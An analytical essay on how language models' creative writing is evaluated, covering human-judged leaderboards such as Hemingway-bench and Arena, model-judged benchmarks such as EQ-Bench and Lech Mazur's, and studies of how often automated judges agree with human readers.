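None of these tests shows whether a new model writes better than an old one. Hemingway-bench, from Surge AI, is one of the more serious attempts to find out. Surge AI sells human evaluation and training data to companies that build models, so showing the value of careful human judges also promotes its business. It built the benchmark partly because EQ-Bench's automated scores agreed with its expert writers as little as 43% of the time.

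The judges were screenwriters, poets, speechwriters, copyeditors and other experienced writers from Surge's platform, all with good records on hundreds of earlier tasks. They made over 5,000 blind pairwise comparisons. Many of the prompts were requests people really make, such as for a bedtime story, a complex business document or an email to a landlord. Surge added harder prompts, including one for a piece in the style of 1950s Beat poetry, to test control of style, consistency over a longer text and the ability to follow creative constraints.

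In the first published ranking, Gemini 3 Flash came top, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Flash ranked above Pro despite being the cheaper model. According to Surge's summary of their comments, the judges found that Gemini 3 Flash had literary flair without sounding pretentious, Gemini 3 Pro was good at worldbuilding and specific details, and Opus 4.5 had the most natural voice.

The version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that developers use was excellent at emails and marketing copy but struggled with creative tasks, where the company's earlier claims had been boldest. The version in ChatGPT was solid for everyday writing and "not flashy". OpenAI had advertised GPT-5.2 for professional work, which it seems to do well.

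The judges' explanations show what they valued more clearly than the ranking does. One prompt asked for a story built on quiet observations and small interactions. In Opus 4.5's answer, a man helps an elderly neighbour look for her lost cat, and they keep up their walks long after he realises the cat is probably dead. The judge admired how the friendship grew and found the humour "just right". The rival story was also about a man, an old woman and a cat, but the judge called it cold and generic, with stock details such as a house that smells of litter. Opus 4.5's premise is touching and can carry a whole story.

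In a later version of Surge AI's leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 is first with 1118 points and Gemini 3.6 Flash is second with 1075, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. By the Elo formula, a 43-point gap means that judges would choose Fable over Gemini about 56% of the time. Anthropic had made no claim about fiction when it launched Fable 5.

The overall rating combines creative, business and everyday writing, so it is an imprecise measure of fiction. A model's rating could rise because it writes better emails, even if its stories haven't improved.

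### The public vote on Arena

Arena, the public blind-voting site formerly called LMArena, collects far more votes but has far less control over who casts them. It has a separate ranking for creative writing, which covered 425 models and 1,508,322 votes on 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 1525 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1521, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon with 1518 each.

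The top four models are practically tied, since a 7-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons. Even the model in fifteenth place, Claude Opus 4.7 without its extra reasoning, was only 43 points behind the leader, so the leader should beat it about 56% of the time.

The November page doesn't give margins of error, but an earlier one did. On 3 March 2026, Arena (2026) had 778,043 votes on 318 models, and the top three looked like this:

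| Rank | Company | Score and margin | Votes | Plausible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | 1487 ± 18 | 1,144 | 1 to 8 |
| 2 | Google | 1484 ± 9 | 5,602 | 1 to 6 |
| 3 | xAI | 1484 ± 24 | 620 | 1 to 10 |

A new model's rank is uncertain because the model starts with few votes, even when the ranking as a whole has many. The leader in March had 1,144 votes, and its true rank might have been eighth. Another week of voting could therefore have changed which company a headline credited with "the best creative writer".

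The lower rankings include a comparison that OpenAI left out when it launched GPT-5. In November, GPT-4.5 ranked 71st for creative writing, and the most recent GPT-4o, from March 2025, ranked 92nd. GPT-5 Chat ranked 138th, and GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting ranked 163rd. Arena's voters therefore preferred the creative writing of the two older models to that of GPT-5, though GPT-5 did beat the original GPT-4o of May 2024, which ranked 203rd.

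These ranks probably exaggerate the differences in quality, because scores in the middle of the list are close together. In March, the 40th and 80th models were 31 points apart, which means the higher-ranked one would be expected to win 54% of comparisons between them. Still, a big improvement in creative writing should have put GPT-5 above both of its predecessors. The result also supports the disappointed users on OpenAI's forum, who could otherwise be dismissed as a vocal minority.

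Surge AI's main objection to Arena is that its users skim. Surge says they often spend only a few seconds on two answers, and so reward confident prose and attractive formatting over coherence and restraint. Surge offers no timings to support this, and it sells a competing product. But the objection is plausible, since Arena doesn't pay people to read carefully, and a contradiction between the first and last page of a story is easy to miss. In one example Surge saw, a character sits down in a diner booth but later falls out of a chair that wasn't in the scene.

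The public on Arena and Surge's experts both ranked Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash well above GPT-5.2 for creative work, though they put the three in different orders. In November, those three models were 14th, 27th and 35th on Arena, and GPT-5.2 with high reasoning was 145th. If skimming had badly distorted the results, the two groups should disagree more than they do.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) argued that Arena let large developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models. Arena replied that its rules don't favour anyone, because any developer may submit as many versions as it likes.

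That answers the complaint about fairness between companies better than the complaint about the scores. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and each score has a margin of error of 18 points. The luckiest version will typically score about 18 points above its true level, which would have been more than enough to change the top of the March table. Votes cast after the release would gradually correct that inflated score. But choosing among versions by public vote also favors whatever wins quick comparisons, which may not be what makes a story good, and later votes wouldn't correct for that.

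Rankings also depend on how the votes are converted into ratings. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) explains that Arena once used the Elo system, in which an adjustable setting controls how far a single win or loss moves a rating. Two organisers who chose different settings could publish different rankings from the same votes.

### Why 350 words can't stand in for a novel

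The five tests differ in almost everything except that the judges didn't know who wrote what:

| Test | Length of text | Who chose the task | Judges | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence | About 350 words | Lawrence | Visitors to his blog | As good as novelists at flash fiction |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Up to 450 words | The researchers and five doctoral students | 28 experts and 516 lay readers | As good as trained writers at imitation |
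| *New York Times* quiz | Under 100 words | The newspaper, with passages chosen by Claude | More than 86,000 readers | As good as famous authors for one paragraph |
| Hemingway-bench | From text messages to stories | Users and Surge AI | Expert writers on Surge's platform | Better than other models |
| Arena | Whatever the user asks for | Users | The same users | Better than other models |

None of these comparisons tests whether a model is a good collaborator, which is what OpenAI mostly claimed. In all three comparisons between models and human writers, the texts were shorter than two printed pages.

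Chakrabarty and colleagues defend their 450-word limit by arguing that a short excerpt isolates the voice and quality that a writer has to sustain in a longer work. They accept that the models they tested couldn't write thousands of words with a consistent theme and a developing plot without help, though they expect this to change. Their argument is reasonable, since a model that can't write one good page won't write 300, but a good excerpt doesn't show that the model can sustain that quality in a longer work.

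If a model contradicts itself in 1% of 350-word passages, someone who reads one passage will almost certainly notice nothing wrong. A 100,000-word novel contains about 286 such passages, and the chance that none of them has a contradiction is 0.99^286, or about 6%. The real chance is probably lower, because a late chapter has many more earlier facts to contradict than a short passage does. Human novelists also make these mistakes, and an editor can correct them.

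Other faults are harder to repair. *Fabula* (2026), a paper on building a writing assistant with professional writers, lists writers' complaints about AI fiction, including repetition, a lack of subtext, and moralistic and predictable endings. A 450-word excerpt from the middle of a scene doesn't need an ending, and repetition is hard to notice at that length because a striking comparison in every other sentence may be enjoyable for a page and exhausting for a chapter. Lawrence noticed this in an AI-written book that someone had presented to him as something else. He didn't find it terrible page by page, but it was repetitive, the plot stopped making sense, and he thought the whole book was awful.

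Lawrence's prediction that people would win every contest between novellas hasn't been tested, and he made it about the models of 2025. An enthusiastic newsletter post about his results mentions that a publisher, Castalia House, was planning a novel-length comparison. Lawrence didn't attempt a longer comparison himself because he couldn't persuade busy authors to write novellas for an experiment, or enough people to read eight of them. Even with eight stories that take a few minutes each to read, more than half of his voters dropped out before the end.

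## Creative-writing benchmarks scored by language models

Lawrence's voters lost interest, but a language model can score thousands of stories. Scoring a new model on EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, the benchmark that xAI cited for Grok 4.1, costs only about $10, according to *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, a guide on the Japanese programming site Qiita. Benchmarks like this can produce a rating within days of a model's release, and newsletters and software companies often rely on them when they say which AI writes best.

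### How EQ-Bench turns 96 pieces into a rating

EQ-Bench's author, Sam Paech, made a third version because the judge could no longer tell the best models apart on the second. The new prompts require things that language models tend to do badly, such as humour, romance, tracking where people and objects are, and unusual first-person narrators. The benchmark's stated aim is to expose weaknesses, not to help models write their best. That is sensible for a ranking, but it makes a rating weak evidence of what a model can do for a writer who prompts it well, as Corey did with GPT-5 mini.

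The Qiita guide describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. The model writes its 96 pieces, three for each of 32 prompts. Its temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less probable tokens, is 0.7. It ignores any token less than a tenth as probable as the likeliest one.
2. A Claude model scores each piece on its own, using a rubric.
3. The benchmark estimates a starting rating from those scores, which shows which other models are close in ability.
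4. The judge compares the model's pieces with its neighbours' pieces for the same prompts. On each of nine criteria it names a winner and marks the margin with one to five plus signs.
5. A rating system called Glicko-2 turns the results into ratings, and the comparisons continue until the ratings settle.

Glicko-2 resembles Elo but also records how uncertain each rating is, so a new model's rating changes faster than an established one's. Codesota's *EQ-Bench Creative Writing Benchmark v3* notes that the benchmark also accounts for the margin of victory. Chess ratings count a checkmate in 15 moves the same as one in 80.

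Six of the nine criteria reward convincing characters, originality, writing quality, coherence, following the prompt, and a sense of world and atmosphere. The other three reward avoiding clichés, flowery wording with showy vocabulary, and needless metaphor or "poetic overload". An editor might well use a similar list. GPT-5 mini's description of clouds that "mulled like soup" should lose points on at least two of the criteria.

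EQ-Bench publishes some of its judge's comments. One prompt asks for a scene in the style of Isaac Asimov, in which a man called Arthur leaves his planet to meet a mysterious party interested in an exotic metal. In *Sample Outputs*, the judge calls GPT-4's prose functional but says it lacks Asimov's precision and clarity. The judge commented more favorably on GPT-4.1 mini's chapter, writing that it "competently executes the brief". But the two chapters end similarly, with Arthur resolving not to be "a mere pawn in this game" in GPT-4's version and reflecting that "pawns could change the game" in GPT-4.1 mini's.

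A judge reading either chapter alone might mark the pawn down as a cliché, but nothing in that chapter shows that another model used it too. The fault has little effect on a direct comparison because both chapters have it. So if every model develops the same bad habit, pairwise ratings will barely reflect it.

### Which biases it corrects

Automated judges tend to prefer longer texts, so EQ-Bench cuts every piece to 4,000 characters, or about 700 English words. This removes most of the advantage of length, but it can also remove the ending of a longer story. Writers complain that AI endings are predictable and moralistic, so the cut may remove the weakest part of some models' stories.

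A judge may also favour whichever text it reads first. Wombatech's *Exploring the Art of AI* explains that the benchmark deals with this by having the judge compare the stories twice, in opposite orders. If the judge picks the first story both times, the two verdicts largely offset each other.

Showy vocabulary and overdone metaphor are harder to correct for, because the only safeguard is the judge's instructions. A judge told to penalise purple prose can still fail to recognise it. Surge AI complains that the model that ranked second on EQ-Bench at the time answered one of its prompts with a metaphor in nearly every sentence.

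The leaderboard also includes counts that a program can make without judgment. The "slop" column measures how often a model uses words and phrases that language models typically overuse. Another column measures how much the model repeats itself across its pieces, and a third gives the share of words with three or more syllables. These appear beside the rating, so a model can rank highly and still have a lot of slop. The repetition count is especially useful because it covers all 96 pieces, which makes it easier to recognise a habit that looks like a choice in one story.

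EQ-Bench is commendably frank about what it leaves uncorrected:

- The judge may prefer its own writing, which would help Claude models.
- It may lean towards cheerful or gloomy stories, and EQ-Bench doesn't know which.
- It punishes erotica severely.
- It may like the stock phrases that the slop column counts.
- It probably has other preferences in style and content that a given reader won't share.

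Models trained for role-play also tend to score poorly, because their prose is casual and conversational. Their low ratings matter less to a writer who wants that kind of prose. EQ-Bench says its scores are not objective and don't represent any particular reader's taste, and it advises people to read the sample outputs for themselves.

### Which Claude model is the judge?

Published descriptions differ on which model judges EQ-Bench v3. Codesota names Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Wombatech and the Qiita guide name the later Claude Sonnet 4, which the guide's command for running the benchmark also specifies. EQ-Bench probably began v3 with the older model and then switched. These descriptions don't establish which judge scored the models of mid-2026, or whether EQ-Bench has switched again.

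Changing the judge changes the preferences behind the scores, so a model's rating could change even though its stories haven't. If Sonnet 4 is still the judge, the judge is much less capable than the models at the top of the list. People can often recognise writing better than their own, but a weak reader may miss a subtle contradiction or mistake a strange metaphor for a profound one.

EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* describes Judgemark, an earlier test meant to compare automated judges, which scored creative writing by 19 models on 36 criteria. Each judge's result was the average of four numbers, two based on correlations and two measuring how well the judge's scores separated one model from another. Separation is necessary for a ranking, since a judge that gives everything 7 out of 10 can't rank models, but it doesn't show that the judge can recognize good writing.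 A judge could separate models very clearly by counting their metaphors. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reliability of off-the-shelf models as judges of creative writing is unclear.

### Lech Mazur's stories with ten ingredients

The developer Lech Mazur gave models much less freedom and used several judges. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes the original version of his benchmark, in which each model wrote 500 stories of roughly 400 to 500 words. Every story had to include ten randomly assigned elements: a character, an object, a core concept, an attribute, an action, a method, a setting, a timeframe, a motivation and a tone.

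Seven language models then graded each story from 0 to 10 on 16 questions, and the reported score was the average. The large number of stories reduces the effect of luck. Averaging seven graders limits the effect of a model favoring its own stories, since an extra point from one grader raises the average by only 0.14, but it doesn't correct for a preference that all seven share.

The required elements make stories easy to compare because every model gets the same task. But the task is unusual, since a 450-word story with ten required elements has to introduce a new one about every 45 words. Many good stories of that length would leave most of them out.

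The rubric's 16 questions cover six general qualities (character, plot, atmosphere, craft, originality and cohesion) and how well the story integrates each of the ten elements. If the questions count equally, a dull story that scores 5 on the qualities and 9 on the elements averages 7.5, while a better story that scores 8 on the qualities and 6 on the elements averages 6.75. The benchmark therefore partly tests the ability to follow awkward instructions, which is useful in a collaborator but is not the same as writing well.

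### Why Mazur dropped the 0–10 scale

In April 2026 Mazur's benchmark moved to pairwise comparison. The case for the change is much the same as for EQ-Bench's redesign. Once most models write tidy stories, judges give them similar marks near the top of the scale. Pairwise comparison makes the judge choose the better of two stories that it might otherwise have scored the same.

The new ratings are "Thurstonian", after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. His method assumes that the quality a judge perceives varies from one story to the next around each model's average, in the shape of a bell curve. In its simplest form,

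chance that A beats B = Φ((rating of A − rating of B) / *s*)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, and *s* sets the scale. Two models with equal ratings each win half the time, and the stronger model wins more often as the gap grows. A one-point gap can't be converted into a win rate unless *s* is known.

The average rating in the pool is always zero, so a model's rating can fall when a better model is added, even if its own writing hasn't changed. Suppose three models have ratings of 2, 0 and −2, and a new one is added with a rating of 4. The average would now be 1, so every rating drops by 1. The new model ends up with 3, and the other three have 1, −1 and −3.

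Epoch AI stopped updating its copy of the benchmark because the new ratings depend on which models are in the pool. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index, which needs scores that correspond to a fixed level of performance. It kept the scores of 50 models from 8 August 2025, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The change has already led to at least one misleading number. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists GPT-5.4 with a "mean score" of 3.2 on Mazur's benchmark on 27 May. That would be a very poor score on the old scale, but GPT-5.4 ranked second out of 25 models, so the 3.2 is almost certainly one of the new relative ratings under an old label.

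### What the gaps at the top mean

Two secondary sources list EQ-Bench ratings for the leading models of spring and early summer 2026. One is *Best LLMs for Writing in 2026* (2026) by EVY, which sells a writing assistant. The other is *This Fable Is Nonfiction*, an AI Marketing Insights newsletter from the week Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.

| Model | 27 April 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
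| Claude Fable 5 | Not yet released | 2189 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2216 | 2184 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2024 | 2028 |

AI Marketing Insights rightly calls the five-point gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.7 a near tie. Luck alone could easily produce a bigger gap. If two equally good models met in 96 comparisons, one would finish at least ten wins ahead more than a third of the time, and a ten-win lead (53–43) is equivalent to 36 Elo points. EQ-Bench reduces the effect of luck by matching each model against several others, but each model still enters only 96 pieces.

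Fable 5 and Opus 4.7 have larger leads over GPT-5.5, of 161 and 156 points respectively. By the Elo formula, they would win about 72% and 71% of comparisons against it, though these percentages are only approximate on EQ-Bench.

The gap between two models' ratings on EQ-Bench reflects how decisively each model wins as well as how often. More plus signs mean a bigger win. Suppose model A wins six comparisons out of ten with one plus sign each time, and model B wins the other four with five plus signs each. A has won more often, but B could be rated higher because it has 20 plus signs to A's six.

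EQ-Bench's scaling also makes it hard to convert a lead in the published ratings into an expected win rate. To keep ratings stable as new models arrive, EQ-Bench fixes DeepSeek-R1 at 1500 and a small model, ministral-3b, at 200, and scales the rest to fit. If the gap between those two was originally 650 points (an invented figure), the scaling would have doubled it to 1,300. Fable 5's published lead of 161 points would then be about 80 original points, and its expected win rate would be 61% instead of 72%. The expected win rate therefore depends heavily on the original gap, which can't be worked out from the published ratings.

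Ratings drift even with fixed anchors. Between the April and June lists, Opus 4.7 lost 32 points and GPT-5.5 gained four. New opponents or a change of judge could have caused this. Comparing Fable 5's June rating with Opus 4.7's April rating would make the older model look 27 points better, although Fable 5 is slightly ahead on the June list.

Other comparisons contain worse errors. LLM Stats ranks Grok 4.1 first on EQ-Bench, although its rating of 1721.9 is 494 points below Opus 4.7's April rating. EVY describes the judges as a panel of human raters, but they are language models. A marketer who reads that may trust the ranking because they think people judged the writing.

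EQ-Bench also has a separate leaderboard for long-form writing, scored from 0 to 100. Doroshenko reports that Fable 5 took first place with 83.0, against 81.8 for Opus 4.7. Fable 5 again leads Opus 4.7 by a small margin, but the 1.2-point gap can't be converted into Elo points.

EQ-Bench's judge is a Claude model and ranks two Claude models first, which raises a reasonable suspicion of self-preference. Human judges have also put Claude models first, with Fable 5 leading Surge AI's expert ranking and Fable 5.2 leading Arena's public vote in November. Claude might therefore lead EQ-Bench even without self-preference, though self-preference may well have widened the lead.

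### OpenAI's models on one scale

The best way to check for progress is to compare ratings from one list on one date. EVY's April list has six OpenAI models, shown here from oldest to newest. The percentages in the last column are rough because they come from the plain Elo formula.

| Model | EQ-Bench rating | Expected wins against the model above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1443 | – |
| o3 | 1731 | 84% |
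| GPT-5.2 | 1644 | 38% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 1817 | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2019 | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2024 | 51% |

The judge scored GPT-5.5 much higher than GPT-4o. Its preference for Claude can't explain the difference, because both models are OpenAI's. The gains were uneven, and the largest single one was 288 points, from GPT-4o to o3. GPT-5.2 then scored 87 points below o3, GPT-5.3 Chat and GPT-5.4 together added 375, and GPT-5.5 added almost nothing.

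The list has no rating for GPT-4.5, GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, so it can't be used to test OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was its best writing collaborator yet. GPT-5.2's low rating is some evidence against that claim, but GPT-5.2 may write worse stories than GPT-5.

Novelcrafter says its *NC Bench* uses objective tests, "not AI judges", for tasks such as writing prose, generating ideas and summarising. GPT-5 scores 86.87% for creative writing, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning scores 91.17%. On the part of the test that covers AI-isms, the stock habits of machine prose, GPT-5 scores slightly higher, at 92.05% to GPT-5.4's 91.56%.

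GPT-5.4 scores higher than GPT-5 overall, but not because its writing sounds less like a machine's. Objective tests also have limits. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite scores best at avoiding AI-isms but only 82.35% for creative writing as a whole, which suggests that avoiding bad habits does little to raise a model's overall score.

GPT-5.4 has a high rating on EQ-Bench and is second on Mazur's benchmark. The two results together are better evidence than either alone, because the benchmarks use different prompts and scoring methods. But both use language models as judges. If Heilig is right that OpenAI trained its models to satisfy such judges, GPT-5.4 could have become better at satisfying them without writing better stories for people. EQ-Bench's ranking also differs from two human rankings. It puts GPT-5.2 140 points above Gemini 3 Pro, while Surge AI's experts and Arena's voters both preferred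 Gemini for creative work.

Both EQ-Bench lists predate GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, so they can't show whether the gains continued. Comparing a new rating for either model with GPT-5.5's June rating of 2028 wouldn't show this either, because GPT-5.5's rating may have changed since. A reliable comparison would need ratings of all three models from the same judge and the same edition of the leaderboard.

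## How far automated judges agree with human readers

EQ-Bench and Mazur's benchmark both rely on language models judging fiction much as human readers do. Researchers test this by counting how often an automated judge prefers the same text in a pair as people did. In recent studies, agreement ranged from 40% to about 82%. Some judges are better than others, but much of this spread comes from differences in the texts and in whose choices the researchers treated as correct.

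### What the 43% figure means

Surge AI reported that EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with its expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". If both had to choose one of two texts, random choices would agree with the experts half the time, and a rate reliably below 50% would mean that the scoring tended to favour the texts the experts rejected. If ties counted as a third answer, chance agreement would be lower, and 43% might be no worse than guessing. Surge doesn't explain how it treated ties.

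It doesn't give the number of comparisons either. In 100 pairs, a judge choosing at random would score 43% or less about one time in ten. A score of 43% would fall outside the usual range of chance only with around 200 pairs or more.

Even 200 comparisons may be too few, because "as little as" implies that 43% is the lowest of several figures, perhaps one for each genre or pair of models. If Surge split its results into ten groups of 50 comparisons, a judge that tossed a coin would average 50%, but its worst group would typically be at about 39%. With 200 comparisons per group, the worst would be about 45%, still close to Surge's figure. An overall rate for the 5,000 comparisons behind Hemingway-bench would be far more informative, with a margin of error of only 1.4 points.

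Surge also says that many leading laboratories have found EQ-Bench scores to be "negatively correlated with good creative writing", but doesn't name them. The 43% is a reason to distrust EQ-Bench's judge on some kinds of text, but it is not an estimate of how often the judge is wrong.

### The story with the hound

Surge AI's better evidence is an example that anyone can check. Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 Instruct, a Chinese model then second on EQ-Bench, each answered a prompt for a short story about going from high school to college, in the style of the American novelist Rita Mae Brown. Surge's *Hemingway-bench* page prints Kimi's story in full.

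The story's first five sentences compare time to a hound circling a tree, leaving home to a hinge swinging shut, and college to amnesia caught from library books. They also include roses "the color of old guilt" and a dish towel that the narrator's mother wrings "like it owed her money". Surge's expert thought this "excessive to the point of parody". Some of the comparisons are good, such as the father polishing his truck "the way some men pet a dog they're about to shoot", which is alarming and reveals a lot about the family. But the expert called the final paragraph gibberish. Its last sentence brings back the hound, which stood for time at the start and now seems to stand for the narrator, or possibly the car.

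The expert also complained that the story isn't about the move to college, because it ends years later with a law degree, two novels and an ex-wife. This is a bit harsh, since most of the story takes place between August and December of the first year.

Several human judges all preferred Gemini's story. EQ-Bench's judge scored Kimi's higher on seven of the nine criteria, giving it 28 plus signs to Gemini's three. Gemini won on avoiding "poetic overload", but by only two plus signs. Kimi got three for coherence, which the expert thought its story lacked, and four for avoiding clichés. A rubric's warning against purple prose therefore has little effect if the same metaphors earn points for character, atmosphere and originality.

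In a second example, where metaphors were not a factor, the prompt asked for a text message from a furious mother to her partner. EQ-Bench's judge preferred a reply laid out like a list of frequently asked questions, which also contradicted the prompt about who would have the children. The judge praised the reply's organisation and transitions, which hardly matter in a text message. In both examples, it preferred the text that displayed more technique, whether or not that suited the task.

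Surge picked these examples, so they show how the judge can fail but not how often. Still, the experts' low opinion of Kimi K2 Instruct extends beyond one story, since the model ranks 33rd of 35 on a later version of Surge's leaderboard.

### Pairs without obvious mistakes

*Beyond Correctness* describes a much larger test, WritingPreferenceBench. Twenty models answered prompts in 51 categories, and an automated filter discarded about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest. This left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in which the annotators had a clear favourite. The researchers also removed pairs with large differences in length, so that a judge couldn't do well by spotting mistakes or rewarding the longer text.

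The pairs were only loosely matched for length. The standard deviation of length was 1,802 for the preferred English texts and 593 for the rejected ones, so many pairs must have been quite unequal. The categories are broader than "creative writing" suggests and include résumés and meeting minutes.

The test covered three kinds of judge. An ordinary reward model reads a text and outputs a number, with no explanation. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to compare two texts for creativity, style and emotional effect. A reasoning reward model is trained specifically to judge and writes out its reasons before its verdict.

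| Kind of judge | Models | Average accuracy | Best result in one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 4 | 52.7% | 62.6% |
| Prompted judge | 14 | 53.9% | 68.7% |
| Reasoning reward model | 3 | about 64.6% | 81.8% |

The paper's summary overstates the advantage of reasoning because it compares one model's 81.8% on the English pairs with the averages of the other two kinds of model. The three reasoning reward models averaged about 12 points more than the ordinary ones, not the 29 that this comparison gives, and one of the three barely beat chance.

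The results probably also contain a copying error, because two ordinary reward models have identical English scores in all eight genres. Correcting it is unlikely to change the 52.7% average much. If one model's true score were 10 points higher, the average would rise by just over a point.

The researchers conclude that judging style may require reasoning in text, but their results with prompted judges cast doubt on this. OpenAI's o3, set to reason at length, agreed with the annotators on 48.1% of the English pairs, while the best prompted judge, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, doesn't reason before answering. Reasoning may help a model that has already learned what to look for, but it doesn't seem to be enough for a model that hasn't.

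The 14 prompted judges agreed with human readers an average of about 53% of the time on English fiction alone, a poor result for pairs on which at least two of three people had agreed.

Newer models have done only slightly better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on a sample of 263 of these pairs. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, Kimi K2.6 55.9%, and the best judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, 63.9%. A rubric raised GPT-5.2's score to 57.2%, but with so few pairs the margin of error is about six points. Most of the other judges did no better with a rubric.

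Chen and colleagues showed the judges each pair of texts in both orders. For 46% of the pairs, GPT-5.2 chose the same position both times, even though the texts had swapped. The figure was 11% for Kimi K2.6 and 79% for the older GPT-4o-mini. On such pairs a judge is right once and wrong once, which pulls its accuracy towards 50%. With those pairs left out, and assuming there were no ties, GPT-5.2 was still right on only about 55% of pairs and Kimi K2.6 on about 57%. Comparing texts in both orders, as EQ-Bench does, therefore corrects for position bias but doesn't bring the judge's choices much closer to the annotators'.

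### Predicting Reddit's votes

Automated judges did much better on LitBench, a benchmark by Fein and colleagues. Its stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories from ideas that others post. In each of the 2,480 test pairs, one story had clearly more upvotes than the other. The researchers excluded stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and required the winner to be the newer story, so that it hadn't won by having more time to collect votes. They also balanced the lengths, because the longer story had been winning about 65% of the time.

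Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best prompted judge and agreed with the votes on 73% of pairs, compared with 71% for DeepSeek-R1 and 70% for GPT-4.1. The researchers then trained much smaller models on 43,827 older pairs, and the best of these reached 78%.

Training a judge to explain its choice before making it lowered its accuracy to 72%, whereas *Beyond Correctness* would suggest an increase. This may have happened because the judges learned from explanations by GPT-4.1, which matched Reddit users' preferences less often than the trained judges did. Imitating those explanations may have made their choices more like GPT-4.1's.

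An upvote shows that someone on the forum liked a story enough to click. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that humour, timing and the author's reputation all affect the count. In one winning story, written in response to a request for a twist ending in 50 words or fewer, a singer performs to thunderous applause, bows, then pours out the shampoo and washes her hair. It's a neat joke, and better than the losing story, in which Satan kills God and the scene turns out to be an asylum. But preferring neat jokes won't help a judge much with a quiet story of 5,000 words.

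Three of the prompt templates the researchers tried asked the model to predict which story would get more votes on Reddit, not which was better. Some of the prompted judges' 73% could therefore reflect knowledge of Reddit.

The trained judge was much less useful on stories by language models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the judge selected the best and worst for each prompt. In a test with 46 crowd workers, people chose the judge's top story 56.4% of the time. The best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart, so either the stories were all rather alike or the judge scored them on qualities that these readers didn't care about. Either would be a problem for a benchmark that has to rank AI stories.

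### Perfect scores for AI stories

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared people with an automated judge on 200 short stories. Half were by people on r/WritingPrompts. The other half came from five models, which wrote 20 stories each: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The 115 readers, nearly all native Italian speakers, did not know who had written what. Neither did the judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Both used a scale from 1 to 5 for 11 qualities, including these:

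| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Llama, human stories | Llama, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

The readers rated the two groups of stories similarly. The only statistically reliable differences were in authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail), where the AI stories scored higher. Llama rated the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities, and gave every AI story a 5 on six of them, including originality and creativity.

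Tutone and colleagues describe this as a strong bias towards AI writing. That is fair for novelty, where Llama's gap between the groups was 0.70 and the readers' was 0.15. For overall creativity the two gaps are nearly the same, at 0.10 and 0.11. The perfect scores are a bigger problem than the gap, since a judge that gives all 100 AI stories a 5 for creativity can't rank the five models that wrote them. The instructions may partly explain these scores, because they define a 5 as clear and strong evidence of a quality, which a competent story can provide without being exceptional.

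The human ratings have weaknesses too. Each story had an average of only 2.2 readers, so its score depended heavily on who read it. Such scores would be hard for even a perfect judge to match. Readers could read the stories in English or Italian, but Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written ones into Italian, so anyone who read those translations was partly rating Gemini's prose. This could have hidden some of the difference between human and AI writing.

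### Do judges favour their own writing?

Tutone and colleagues call Llama's behaviour self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories. Self-preference strictly means that a judge favours its own text more than the quality justifies. This is hard to measure because a strong model that prefers its own answer may be right. Researchers have therefore concentrated on cases where the judge's own answer was worse.

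Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out a flaw in this method. If a model got a question wrong, it probably finds the question hard and will be unsure which of two answers is right. Its votes will then be partly random, and many will go to its own wrong answer by luck. The researchers' solution was to have the same judge look at the same question again, with another model's wrong answer in place of its own:

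self-preference = chance of choosing its own wrong answer − chance of choosing another model's wrong answer

On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own inferior answers 39.1% of the time, only 6.8 points more often than it chose other models' inferior answers. Across all the experiments, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

The experiments used fairly old models and covered tasks such as maths, code, translation and summaries, but not fiction. The correction also removed less of the effect on the more subjective tasks, 79% on AlpacaEval compared with about 99% on a set of maths problems. More self-preference might remain with stories, where no answer is wrong and a fair substitute for the judge's own text is harder to find.

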